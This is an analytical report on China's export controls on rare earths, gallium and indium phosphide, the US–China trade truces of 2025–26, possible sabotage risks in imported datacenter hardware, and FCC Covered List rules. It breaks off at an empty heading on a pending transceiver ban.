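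Transceivers need rare earths for their isolators, which let light out of the laser but not back in. The light passes through a polarising filter and then through a garnet crystal in a magnetic field, which turns its polarisation by 45 degrees. The garnet turns any reflected light another 45 degrees in the same direction, so its polarisation is at right angles to the original light and the filter blocks it. The garnet usually contains bismuth and a rare earth such as terbium or gadolinium. China has put all three under export licensing.

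### Mining, refining and reserves

Akimitsu scores each mineral by country at three stages, using the HHI:

| Mineral | Largest miner | Largest refiner | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China, 69% | China, 90% | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Graphite | China, 78% | China, 93% | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | Congo, 73% | China, 79% | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
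| Copper | Chile, 23% | China, 48% | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |

Concentration rises at each stage for every mineral in the table. All the scores are calculated by country, so the comparison avoids a weakness of Akimitsu's wider ranking, which mixes firms and countries. The refining scores are the least certain.

Akimitsu concludes that this concentration comes from what countries built, not from where the minerals are found. Cobalt is the clearest case, since China holds 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the metal. The argument is weaker for rare earths, because China also has about half the reserves. Still, Brazil has a quarter of them and mines almost none.

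Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it from the liquor used to turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

Indium is also a by-product, in this case of zinc, and China refines about 70 per cent of it. When the price of indium rises, smelters can recover more from the zinc they already process, but they have little reason to process more zinc just for a trace metal.

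### Who makes indium phosphide wafers?

To make an indium phosphide wafer, a manufacturer combines very pure indium with phosphorus, grows a single large crystal and slices it. Growing large crystals with few defects is difficult, and few companies do it. Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT together make almost 80 per cent of the world's indium phosphide wafers, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes about 10 per cent, according to *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026).

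AXT has its headquarters in California but makes most of its wafers in China, where officials decide whether those wafers may leave the country. The HHI doesn't measure this control, which is what matters here. If AXT and Sumitomo each had 40 per cent of the market, the HHI would be about 3,300 by firm and at least 4,100 by country, whether AXT counted as American or Chinese.

Sumitomo has reported no effect on its production from China's controls. That suggests it can get enough indium, which South Korea and Japan also refine. The bottleneck is therefore wafer production rather than indium supply. Sumitomo uses much of its output itself, so other laser makers cannot simply switch to it.

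The Chinese maker Yunnan Germanium is spending $28 million to expand its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. That is a small sum for the AI industry, which suggests that skill and time limit new suppliers more than money does.

### The controls in order

China's main controls on minerals each followed closely on a foreign restriction or tariff:

| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Status in early December 2026 |
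|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch licensing of chipmaking tools | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | New American controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but still in force for military use |
| February 2025 | Licences for indium phosphide, tungsten, tellurium, bismuth and molybdenum products | A 10% American tariff | In force |
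| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | "Liberation Day" tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, processing equipment, some battery materials and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | American blacklist rule for affiliates | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing cited national security and made no public demand when it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium. If the aim was to deter further US chip controls, it failed, because Washington tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

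China imposed the December 2024 ban after the second of those rounds, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes it as widely seen as retaliation. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu, but the United States kept its new controls on HBM.

A ban on exports to one country is hard to enforce when the goods take up so little space. The world makes about 909 tonnes of low-purity gallium a year, which would fit in a few dozen shipping containers. Antimony shows the clearest sign of re-export. In the five months after the ban, American customs recorded more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in nearly the whole of the previous three years, although neither country mines much antimony. American buyers could still get the metal, but they paid more for it.

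### Licences for indium phosphide

According to *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026), the February 2025 measure covered indium phosphide, as well as the indium compounds that laser makers use to grow layers on the wafer and the related production technology. The measure did not stop the tariffs, which Washington doubled a month later.

The effect on AXT was severe. Its Chinese subsidiary received its first export permits only in late June 2025, almost five months after the controls began. AXT's indium phosphide revenue that quarter was $3.6 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. It rose to $13.1 million the next quarter and reached $54.3 million by the third quarter of 2026. Some of the first increase must have come from delayed orders, and most of the later growth came from demand for AI hardware.

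The delays disrupted wafer supplies to two of AXT's Taiwanese customers, the optical product makers VPEC and LandMark, and LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo. The average price of a six-inch wafer has risen by 250 per cent to $5,000 since the controls began. Licensing cannot explain all of the increase, because demand was outgrowing supply anyway. Lumentum said in July 2026 that its shipments were more than 30 per cent below customer demand, even though it had expanded quickly.

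The price of indium phosphide wafers hardly matters to datacenter builders. If AXT's $54.3 million was about 40 per cent of world sales, all the wafers sold in that quarter cost about $136 million. Datacenter transceivers brought in $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so wafers make up less than 2 per cent of the price of a transceiver, and the 250 per cent rise added little more than 1 per cent.

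The licences also favour Chinese laser makers, because AXT needs no permit to sell to them. China accounted for over half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. AXT's subsidiary has promised one customer, Nanjing Casela, priority for wafers in 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT’s Tongmei*. The rule may therefore help China make more of the lasers that its transceiver companies now buy largely from American and Japanese firms. Chen and Mo found no evidence that Beijing planned this. An employee of one Chinese wafer maker said there was no sign that officials would favour domestic firms over AXT when granting permits.

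American companies raised the licence delays with their government, and Jim Anderson, the chief executive of Coherent, joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing in May 2026 partly to discuss them. Late that month China began approving a new batch of wafer exports, but industry sources expected the shortage to continue, according to *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026). The licence system lets Beijing offer a batch of permits at one summit and keep the requirement in place for the next.

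### Rare earths and the truces of 2025

Two days after President Trump announced the Liberation Day tariffs in April 2025, China required licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. This time the rules applied to every country, which made re-export harder. Carmakers felt the shortage first, because their motors and sensors contain many small magnets. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week.

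China wanted lower tariffs, and it soon got them. At Geneva on 12 May the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent, and China cut its own from 125 to 10 per cent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) presents the deal as China's agreement to reduce its tariffs and end its retaliation. Rare earths were only part of the pressure on Washington. Tariffs above 100 per cent had nearly stopped much of the trade between the two countries, and American importers and investors wanted relief too.

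Within weeks, Washington accused Beijing of issuing licences too slowly and restricted sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts. The two governments reached a second agreement in London in June, and Washington lifted those restrictions by early July as licences began to arrive. The exchange left China no better off, because the restrictions had not existed before the dispute over licences.

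On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls. They covered holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, along with processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They also covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Companies making the most advanced chips would have had to apply for approval case by case. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

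President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October measures for a year and lifted, for now, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also agreed to end investigations of American chip companies, according to Fortune (2025). The United States dropped the tariff threat and suspended the affiliates rule for a year.

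The Busan deal also covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. In September the Dutch government had issued an order giving it control over the company's decisions, and Beijing had stopped Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting the simple chips that carmakers use. *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (TVB News, 2025) reports that China agreed to let shipments resume. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia sells few parts that matter to AI, but the case shows how quickly a European government can give way when the last step of production is in China.

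### Extensions in 2026

The two governments described the Busan deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, but the April 2025 licensing requirements stayed in place. BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that exports of yttrium and scandium, which chip and aircraft makers use, remained especially tight.

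After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House (2026) used weaker wording, saying that China would "address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* takes the change as a sign that Washington had implicitly accepted the licence system. China's own summary did not mention rare earths.

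President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 brought no breakthrough on minerals. The two sides agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended the truce by two months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China and US agree to continue key trade talks*. The American statement referred to returning rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", but ANI's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) gives no figure for those levels.

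The suspensions were due to lapse in November. On 9 November China extended the pause on the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that these steps suspend measures aimed at the United States but do not remove China's system of controls.

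The American suspension of the affiliates rule also expires on 10 January, so each side can restore its measure when the other does. The day after the second Chinese extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

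In October 2026, China also proposed extending its export controls beyond materials to 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported that month. American builders do not need these technologies for their hardware, so the proposal adds little to China's leverage over datacenter supplies.

### Which episodes show that the leverage works?

The events of October 2025 are the best evidence of a bargain. China announced its controls ten days after the affiliates rule, the two governments suspended both measures in one deal, and they have since given both the same expiry date. The broadest part of the controls, covering foreign-made goods, was due to start in December 2025 but never did. Beijing obtained the suspension of the affiliates rule largely through a threat, which was credible because there had been shortages the previous spring.

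This is limited evidence of China's leverage. The affiliates rule was a month old, and Washington lost little by giving it up. The older controls on accelerators, memory and lithography machines stayed in place. Washington loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing then kept those chips out, so it had probably not used its leverage to get them. The United States was also threatening tariffs at Busan, and it is unclear from the record how much of the outcome was due to China's rare earths and how much to its wish to avoid the tariffs.

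There is better evidence of damage from the April 2025 rare-earth licensing rules. Within weeks, factories stopped and the tariffs came down. The gallium, germanium and antimony measures did not visibly stop factories or bring down tariffs, even though China's share of gallium is higher than its share of rare earths. This is probably because the 2024 ban applied to one country, so traders elsewhere could still buy and re-export, while the April rules applied to every country and reached car factories with small stocks and powerful owners.

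Indium phosphide is an intermediate case. The shortage helped bring an American chief executive to Beijing and get indium mentioned in a summit statement, but no published concession corresponds to it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group told Chen and Mo that Beijing can slow the materials upstream without blocking finished optical products. That would spare Innolight's sales to American hyperscalers, at least at first. But Innolight buys lasers from Coherent and Lumentum, so a long wafer shortage would affect its own production.

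### How fast have alternatives grown?

Gallium is a discouraging case. Its HHI rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, which implies that China's share grew from about 97 to 99 per cent, despite more than two years of licensing and a ban. The technical barrier is low. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and could add equipment to recover the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. But a company that builds such a plant risks the same fate as the German and Hungarian ones if Beijing lets cheap exports resume.

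Governments could deal with that risk fairly cheaply by stockpiling gallium. At an assumed $1,000 a kilogram, a year's worth of the world's gallium would cost about $0.9 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of the price of a gigawatt datacenter. A stockpile for American chipmakers alone would cost much less. Stockpiles would be hard to fill during a ban, so the best time to buy is during the suspensions.

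Rare earths have attracted more money. The United States mines 13 per cent of the world's supply at one site, Mountain Pass in California, and until April 2025 the mine's owner, MP Materials, sent much of the output to China for refining. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the company and guaranteed it a minimum price for its neodymium. Australia's Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025. These projects rightly focus on refining, but a new mine typically takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production.

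Buyers have made more progress by using smaller amounts of rare earths. Rare-earth use per unit is nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level, and the US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, manufacturers would cut the dysprosium and terbium in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. Recycling contributes little because collectors recover less than 5 per cent of old magnets.

Most of the visible growth in indium phosphide wafer capacity is in China. AXT has doubled its capacity in 2026 and plans to double it again in 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. Its customers are paying for that expansion. Lumentum, a leading American laser maker, signed a contract for AXT's wafers to the end of 2031 and paid $43.5 million in advance, tying itself more closely to Chinese plants despite the licences. Outside China, Coherent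 is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas, though some of that may be for making lasers from wafers rather than growing crystals. Analysts say a new wafer plant takes two to three years.

Laser makers outside China would therefore struggle to absorb a cut-off of these wafers. AXT makes perhaps 40 per cent of the world's supply and sells about half of it inside China, so its exports may meet around 30 per cent of what laser makers elsewhere need. If Beijing stopped all these exports, and other producers took two years to open plants and then added 3 per cent of foreign demand each month, the gap would last almost three years. Buyers would need nearly nine months' stock to cover it. Existing producers could probably expand sooner, shortening the gap. But AXT is rationing all its customers, so few can have built up close to nine months' stock.

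Easing the controls can protect China's position as well. Rare-earth material from outside China can cost up to ten times as much as Chinese material, according to an industry association cited by S&P Global (2026), partly because Chinese supply is uncertain. If Beijing let exports flow freely, prices would fall and foreign projects would lose customers. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) reports that this could threaten billions of dollars of American public money. A guaranteed minimum price like the one MP Materials has would protect a refinery, but most prospective producers of gallium and indium phosphide don't have one.

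## Could imported datacenter parts be used for spying or sabotage?

A government can withhold only goods that have not yet shipped, but equipment already in a datacenter could give it a different kind of leverage if the maker had hidden a function in it. Stockpiling spare parts would not protect the owner, since the spares might contain the same function. Public evidence does not support the fear that Chinese optical transceivers steal data. They could more plausibly disrupt a network. Parts that connect to outside networks, such as inverters, are more worrying.

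Hidden sabotage makes a poor bargaining tool. A government that threatened to use it would reveal that it existed, and the target would start removing the parts. Using it would also ruin the manufacturer's foreign sales, which make up most of Innolight's revenue. Both drawbacks matter much less in a war. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the US Federal Communications Commission, points out in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers* that Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates in March, so at least one government already treats datacenters as targets.

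### What could a transceiver do?

Reuters reported in August 2026 that American officials feared Chinese transceivers could steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, reports that analysts and consultants consider the concern valid but so far hypothetical.

A transceiver's controller runs built-in software, called firmware, that operators can update after installation. But the transceiver has no outside management connection, according to Cignal AI, and operators manage it through the non-Chinese switch it plugs into. A command from China would have to get through the switch first.

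Stealing data through an 800G optical module would be very hard. The module carries up to 100 gigabytes a second in each direction but has only a little memory, and Cignal AI says it cannot analyse traffic at that speed. Even if a module copied a small sample, it could send the copy only along its own fibre or back into the switch, and both usually lead to more of the operator's own equipment.

Encryption also makes spying harder. Quinn writes that hyperscalers encrypt traffic before it reaches the module, and cites Microsoft's statement that encryption is on by default within and between its cloud regions. Cignal AI says only that hyperscalers "in many cases" specify MACsec, a standard for encrypting individual links. Some links may therefore carry readable data, which is protected mainly because the module has no way to send it out.

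The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, told a House subcommittee in January that transceivers and similar components collect data and are vulnerable to attack. It compared them to lidar, but unlike a lidar sensor, which records its surroundings, a transceiver only converts the signals that pass through it.

Malware would be more serious, because a switch does have a management connection, and an infected switch could do much more harm than a broken link. To infect the switch, a module would have to exploit an existing flaw in its software. Quinn found no documented case of a transceiver doing this. Switch makers can fix such flaws without the module manufacturer's help, though nobody can be sure that they have found them all.

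Quinn considers disruption the only plausible harm of the three. A module can stop working or garble its data without a route for sending data out and without breaking any encryption. Swarztrauber argues that compromised firmware could degrade or disable links. The operator would have to install that firmware in an update, or the maker would have to load it at the factory. A maker could also alter a chip so that it misbehaves only after some rare event. Researchers showed in a 2013 simulation that such a change was feasible, and a later team built one into a working chip, but neither team worked on transceivers.

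Cignal AI concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk". It gives good reasons not to fear spying, but they do not rule out a module that fails at a chosen moment. Quinn's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better.

Operators routinely replace faulty modules, so sabotage would matter only if many failed together. In the worst case, all of the roughly 1.9 million modules at a gigawatt site would fail. At five minutes per module, 500 technicians would need about eight working weeks to replace them. If the site came back steadily over that time, the owner would lose the equivalent of about four weeks' use, worth roughly $650 million by Epoch AI's cost model. The shortage of non-Chinese modules would prolong the outage.

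### The case that the risk is real

In an order adopted in July 2026, the FCC (2026) argues more generally that anyone involved in designing or manufacturing a chip could build in malicious logic, which antivirus programs and firewalls generally cannot detect and a software patch may not remove. The order cites comments from David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, another Washington research organisation, who named transceivers as parts that attackers could exploit and called the risks especially pronounced in datacenters. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026).

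The FCC's warnings are good reasons to worry about chips in general, but they prove little about transceivers. The FCC warns that compromised components could "access, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" communications, a phrase from its 2021 order against the Chinese carrier China Telecom. A carrier can store traffic and decide where it goes, but a transceiver can't. The FCC also warns that bad hardware can undermine encryption. That is true of the chips that do the encrypting, but on an encrypted link the data is encrypted before it reaches the transceiver. The FCC's example of a real attack is AcidRain, which wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022. It was malware that attackers sent to the modems, not something the manufacturer had hidden in them.

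As the FCC points out, anyone in the supply chain could tamper with a chip, so the nationality of a module's maker is also a poor guide to the module's safety. Innolight's modules usually contain American processors, and American modules may contain Chinese parts.

In October 2025, the chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and several other House committees raised similar concerns about connected products in a letter to the Commerce Department. They warned that companies abroad can control or update such products and asked the department to consider restricting Chinese suppliers in sectors including AI datacenter equipment, energy storage, industrial controls and robotics. Their list included the inverter maker Sungrow and the controls company Hollysys but did not cover transceivers. They identified companies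 and their owners but did not describe any tampering.

Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) objects that Washington has offered no public evidence of espionage. American agencies may have classified evidence. The newspaper is Chinese and has an interest in the dispute, but Quinn also found no public basis for the espionage claim. The vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that the government's real aim was to remove a supply chokepoint. Swarztrauber openly makes the supply argument, warning that China could withhold replacement equipment in a conflict. This argument is stronger than the spying argument because it does not depend on the parts having hidden functions.

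### Supermicro and other precedents

In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" their denials. Quinn knows of no public confirmation of a hidden implant in any commercial computing hardware. Independent experts could largely settle such a claim by examining an affected board, so one that still rests on unnamed sources years later deserves little weight.

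But governments have tampered with equipment bound for particular buyers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment to install implants. Israel rigged pagers with explosives, sold them to Hezbollah through front companies, and detonated them in Lebanon in 2024. Hiding something in millions of modules for the world's largest technology companies would be riskier, because any one of them might find it and warn the rest.

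### Parts that do connect to outside networks

Inverters are a stronger case for concern. Makers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop the devices communicating directly with China, but a cellular radio could bypass a firewall. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. According to TechCentral, one of Reuters' two unnamed sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios.

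Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, and pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the claims. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo". An unlisted radio can also have an innocent explanation, because a manufacturer may use the same circuit board in several products.

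Ordinary remote access may be enough to disrupt equipment. Reuters reported that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. The incident, whose scale is unclear, involved a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American company Sol-Ark.

American agencies have since concluded that foreign firms could turn inverters off or use them to collect data, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). An August update extended that finding to inverters with wired connections (Mondaq, *FCC Issues Updates To Covered List Entry On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). Datacenters are exposed mainly through solar farms and large batteries, because the inverters in their backup power supplies often come from Western companies.

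The table compares inverters with other parts. The harms it lists are judgements based on what each part does, and nobody has publicly documented most of them in a datacenter.

| Part | Usual connection | Most plausible harm | Chinese makers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceiver | Through the switch only | Broken links | At least 73% of sales at 800G and above |
| Grid-connected inverter | Often the maker's remote service | Loss of solar or battery power | Dominant worldwide |
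| Coolant distribution unit (CDU) | Building's control network | Loss of cooling | Not leading in American AI sites |
| Power meter | Building's control network | False readings, leaked data on power use | No reliable figure |
| Mobile robot | Wireless | Filming the halls, unsafe movement | Dominant in humanoids, but few in datacenters |
| Cold plate, plain battery cell | None | None by remote command | Varies |

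A failure in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) would affect more chips than a failure in a transceiver. One 2-megawatt CDU can serve about 13 racks of 150 kilowatts, or more than 900 accelerators. The chips shut down when they overheat, so the likely result is lost computing time rather than ruined hardware. Chinese CDUs could become more common in American datacenters, since the Chinese manufacturer Envicool has been in talks with Google.

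A humanoid or four-legged robot is better suited to spying than a transceiver because it carries cameras and can move around the site. The FCC's fact sheet warns that foreign governments could use the data these robots collect or take control of the robots. The danger is small for now because few datacenters use them.

China has similar worries about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. An accelerator normally works on decrypted data, so a compromised one could in principle reveal much more than a compromised transceiver, though it would still need a way to send the data out of the datacenter.

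### Defences

Encryption protects data from the parts that carry it, as long as trusted equipment does the encrypting and holds the keys, but it doesn't stop a link from failing.

Firmware checks address part of that problem. Many devices accept an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, which stops outsiders' updates but not a malicious one from the maker. A cautious buyer therefore also tests and approves each version, then checks that the installed copies match it. Blocking updates would leave known flaws in place, so the FCC has issued waivers, which run until 2029, letting makers keep updating foreign drones and routers that it approved before restricting new models.

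Operators can also isolate the network that controls pumps, meters and batteries, so that these devices cannot reach the internet and outsiders cannot reach them. This would stop a maker from using its normal remote access. It would not stop a hidden cellular radio, so buyers also need to open some of the equipment and look. If a share p of the units contains an extra part, the chance of finding at least one by opening n units at random is

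1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of units contain an added part, opening 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the share is 1 in 10,000, the buyer must open about 30,000 for the same chance. Rare tampering is therefore harder to find, but it does less damage unless the attacker can choose where the units go. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise the added part, and they might miss a change inside a chip.

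The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) also seeks comment on requiring bills of materials, which list a device's hardware and software components. The list would help an operator find every device containing a suspect chip, but it would not reveal tampering, and its accuracy would depend on the supplier that wrote it.

Buying from several makers limits the damage from any one of them, but the way an operator mixes the modules matters. A link fails if either of its two modules does. If a share q of the modules fails and the operator has placed them at random, the share of links lost is

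1 − (1 − q)²

If half the modules were affected, three-quarters of the links would fail. Using the same maker's modules at both ends of every link would reduce that to half. Using only one maker's modules in each cluster would be better, because the unaffected clusters could keep running large jobs. But a company can diversify only if it can get the modules, and non-Chinese makers sell too few of the fastest ones.

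## What is the United States doing to keep Chinese parts out, and at what cost?

The United States keeps out foreign equipment mainly through the Covered List, which names products for which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves no new models. The list includes foreign-made drones, consumer routers, mobile robots and some inverters. Officials have drafted a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, but by early December 2026 the FCC had not published one. When supplies ran short under an earlier ban, officials issued exemptions. That would be harder to repeat with transceivers, because the companies officials want to exclude make most of the fastest ones.

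### How the Covered List works

The FCC regulates devices that can cause radio interference. These include transceivers, inverters and robots, because their fast digital circuits give off radio energy as a side effect. Nobody may import or sell a new model of such a device without an equipment authorisation. Some models need a certificate from a private body that the FCC recognises. For others, the supplier tests the model and declares that it meets the rules. Equipment on the Covered List cannot be authorised either way.

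The FCC can list equipment only after Congress, the Commerce Department or a national security body determines that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and it must then do so. On 27 July 2026 a panel of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its determinations on inverters and robots, and the FCC (2026) listed both the next day. A transceiver ban would therefore depend on the White House and the security agencies, which helps explain why companies have taken their objections to them.

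Companies may keep importing and selling models that the FCC approved before a listing, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A manufacturer cannot even replace a scarce chip in an approved model unless the FCC grants a waiver.

Old models have limited protection because, since October 2025, FCC rules have let the agency stop their import without revoking their approval. In June 2026 the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology used this power against equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, such as older products from Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Small dealers objected, including one that earned all its revenue from Hikvision. The FCC acknowledged the lost sales but gave more weight to national security. Owners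 may keep using equipment they have already bought.

The June order did not affect anything listed since 2025. But Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, describes a separate proposal to stop imports of approved "military-grade" foreign drones. A hyperscaler that plans to keep buying approved Chinese modules for years cannot be sure that the FCC will let it.

### From named companies to whole categories

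| Listed | Equipment | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment; Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment for security uses | Import ban on older models, June 2026 |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical parts | Exemptions for Pentagon-cleared drones, mostly American-made ones and toys |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Approvals for individual makers from April, hardware waivers from May |
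| July 2026 | Foreign-made inverters | Narrower definition from August |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made mobile robots | Approvals possible for individual makers |

Until December 2025, most entries on the FCC's Covered List named companies. The FCC (2025) then listed drones and drone parts produced in any foreign country, after federal agencies determined that such products "must be produced in the United States". For inverters and robots, the agencies cited both the risk of cyberattack and dependence on foreign supply. The government can therefore list a product without evidence that anyone has tampered with it.

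These entries have little effect on datacenters. The router entry covers consumer models (In Compliance, *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Consumer Routers to Covered List*), so it does not apply to the large switches in server halls. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the robot entry as covering ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), work at a distance from their operator, and combine a sensor, a network connection and control software. That includes humanoids, four-legged inspection robots, robot vacuum cleaners and robotic lawnmowers. Factory arms bolted to the floor should fall outside it because they are not mobile.

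Officials rewrote the inverter entry 23 days after it appeared. The revised entry, which the FCC (2026) published on 20 August, covers only inverters that run in parallel with the public grid and contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication or control. It excludes inverters built in the United States from mostly American parts and those that qualify for a tax credit for American manufacturing, which Congress denies to products made with material help from certain foreign entities.

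An ordinary uninterruptible power supply feeds the server halls rather than the grid, so the entry probably doesn't cover it. Solar farms and large batteries beside a datacenter often feed the grid, so the entry probably covers their inverters.

### The component rule

Until 13 October 2026, a company on the FCC's Covered List could still sell most kinds of chips to other manufacturers, who built them into devices that the FCC would approve. Under a rule in force since then, the FCC refuses any device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a listed company if it would refuse the same device made by that company.

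The FCC took most of its definition from an older rule on digital devices. A part counts if it uses digital techniques and generates more than 9,000 timing pulses a second. Transceivers, battery-management systems and motor controllers meet that test, while plain battery cells, bare motors and cables do not.

The rule changes little for AI datacenters, because it applies only to parts from companies on the list. Quinn points out that the list does not include the largest Chinese transceiver makers. A network switch with a Huawei chip cannot get a new approval, but one with Innolight modules can.

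Some commenters wanted the FCC to go much further. It considered banning components from every company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, but decided it had too little evidence to do so for now. One commenter, Chris McGuire, asked it to list the Chinese chipmakers from which federal agencies may not buy, including SMIC. The FCC replied that it couldn't do this without a determination from an authorised body. If it received one, a server or a pump controller could lose its approval because of a single cheap Chinese chip, so the effects could be much wider than those of a transceiver ban.

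### Place of assembly or ownership?

The recent entries go by where a product is made, using a test borrowed from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. This can have very different effects from a rule based on who owns the factory. An inverter counts as domestic if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. Arnold & Porter emphasises that American companies get no special treatment if they assemble abroad.

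The table applies three possible rules to transceivers, before any exemptions:

| Module | Ban on Chinese-owned makers | Ban on assembly in China | Buy American test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm, assembled in China | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Chinese firm, assembled in Thailand | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| American firm, assembled in China | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| American firm, assembled in Malaysia | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
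| American firm, assembled in Texas from mostly foreign parts | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Chinese firm, assembled in Texas from mostly American parts | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

Innolight and Eoptolink could get around a ban on assembly in China by using their plants in Southeast Asia. A ban on Chinese ownership would address the fear of sabotage more directly, though officials would have to decide how to treat subsidiaries with outside investors, such as Innolight's TeraHop. The Buy American test would exclude nearly every transceiver on the market. Even a module assembled in Texas would probably fail it, because the most advanced signal processors come from TSMC in Taiwan and many other parts come from China.

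In practice the exemptions would decide who can sell, so a rule that never mentioned China could work much like a ban on Chinese-owned manufacturers. A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon or, for some products, the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. It has to disclose its ownership and supply chain and present a plan for moving production to the United States. The early router approvals went to Netgear, Adtran and Amazon, all American companies. Coherent would probably get an approval for its transceivers, and Innolight, which the Pentagon considers a Chinese military company, probably would not.

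### The transceiver ban that has not arrived

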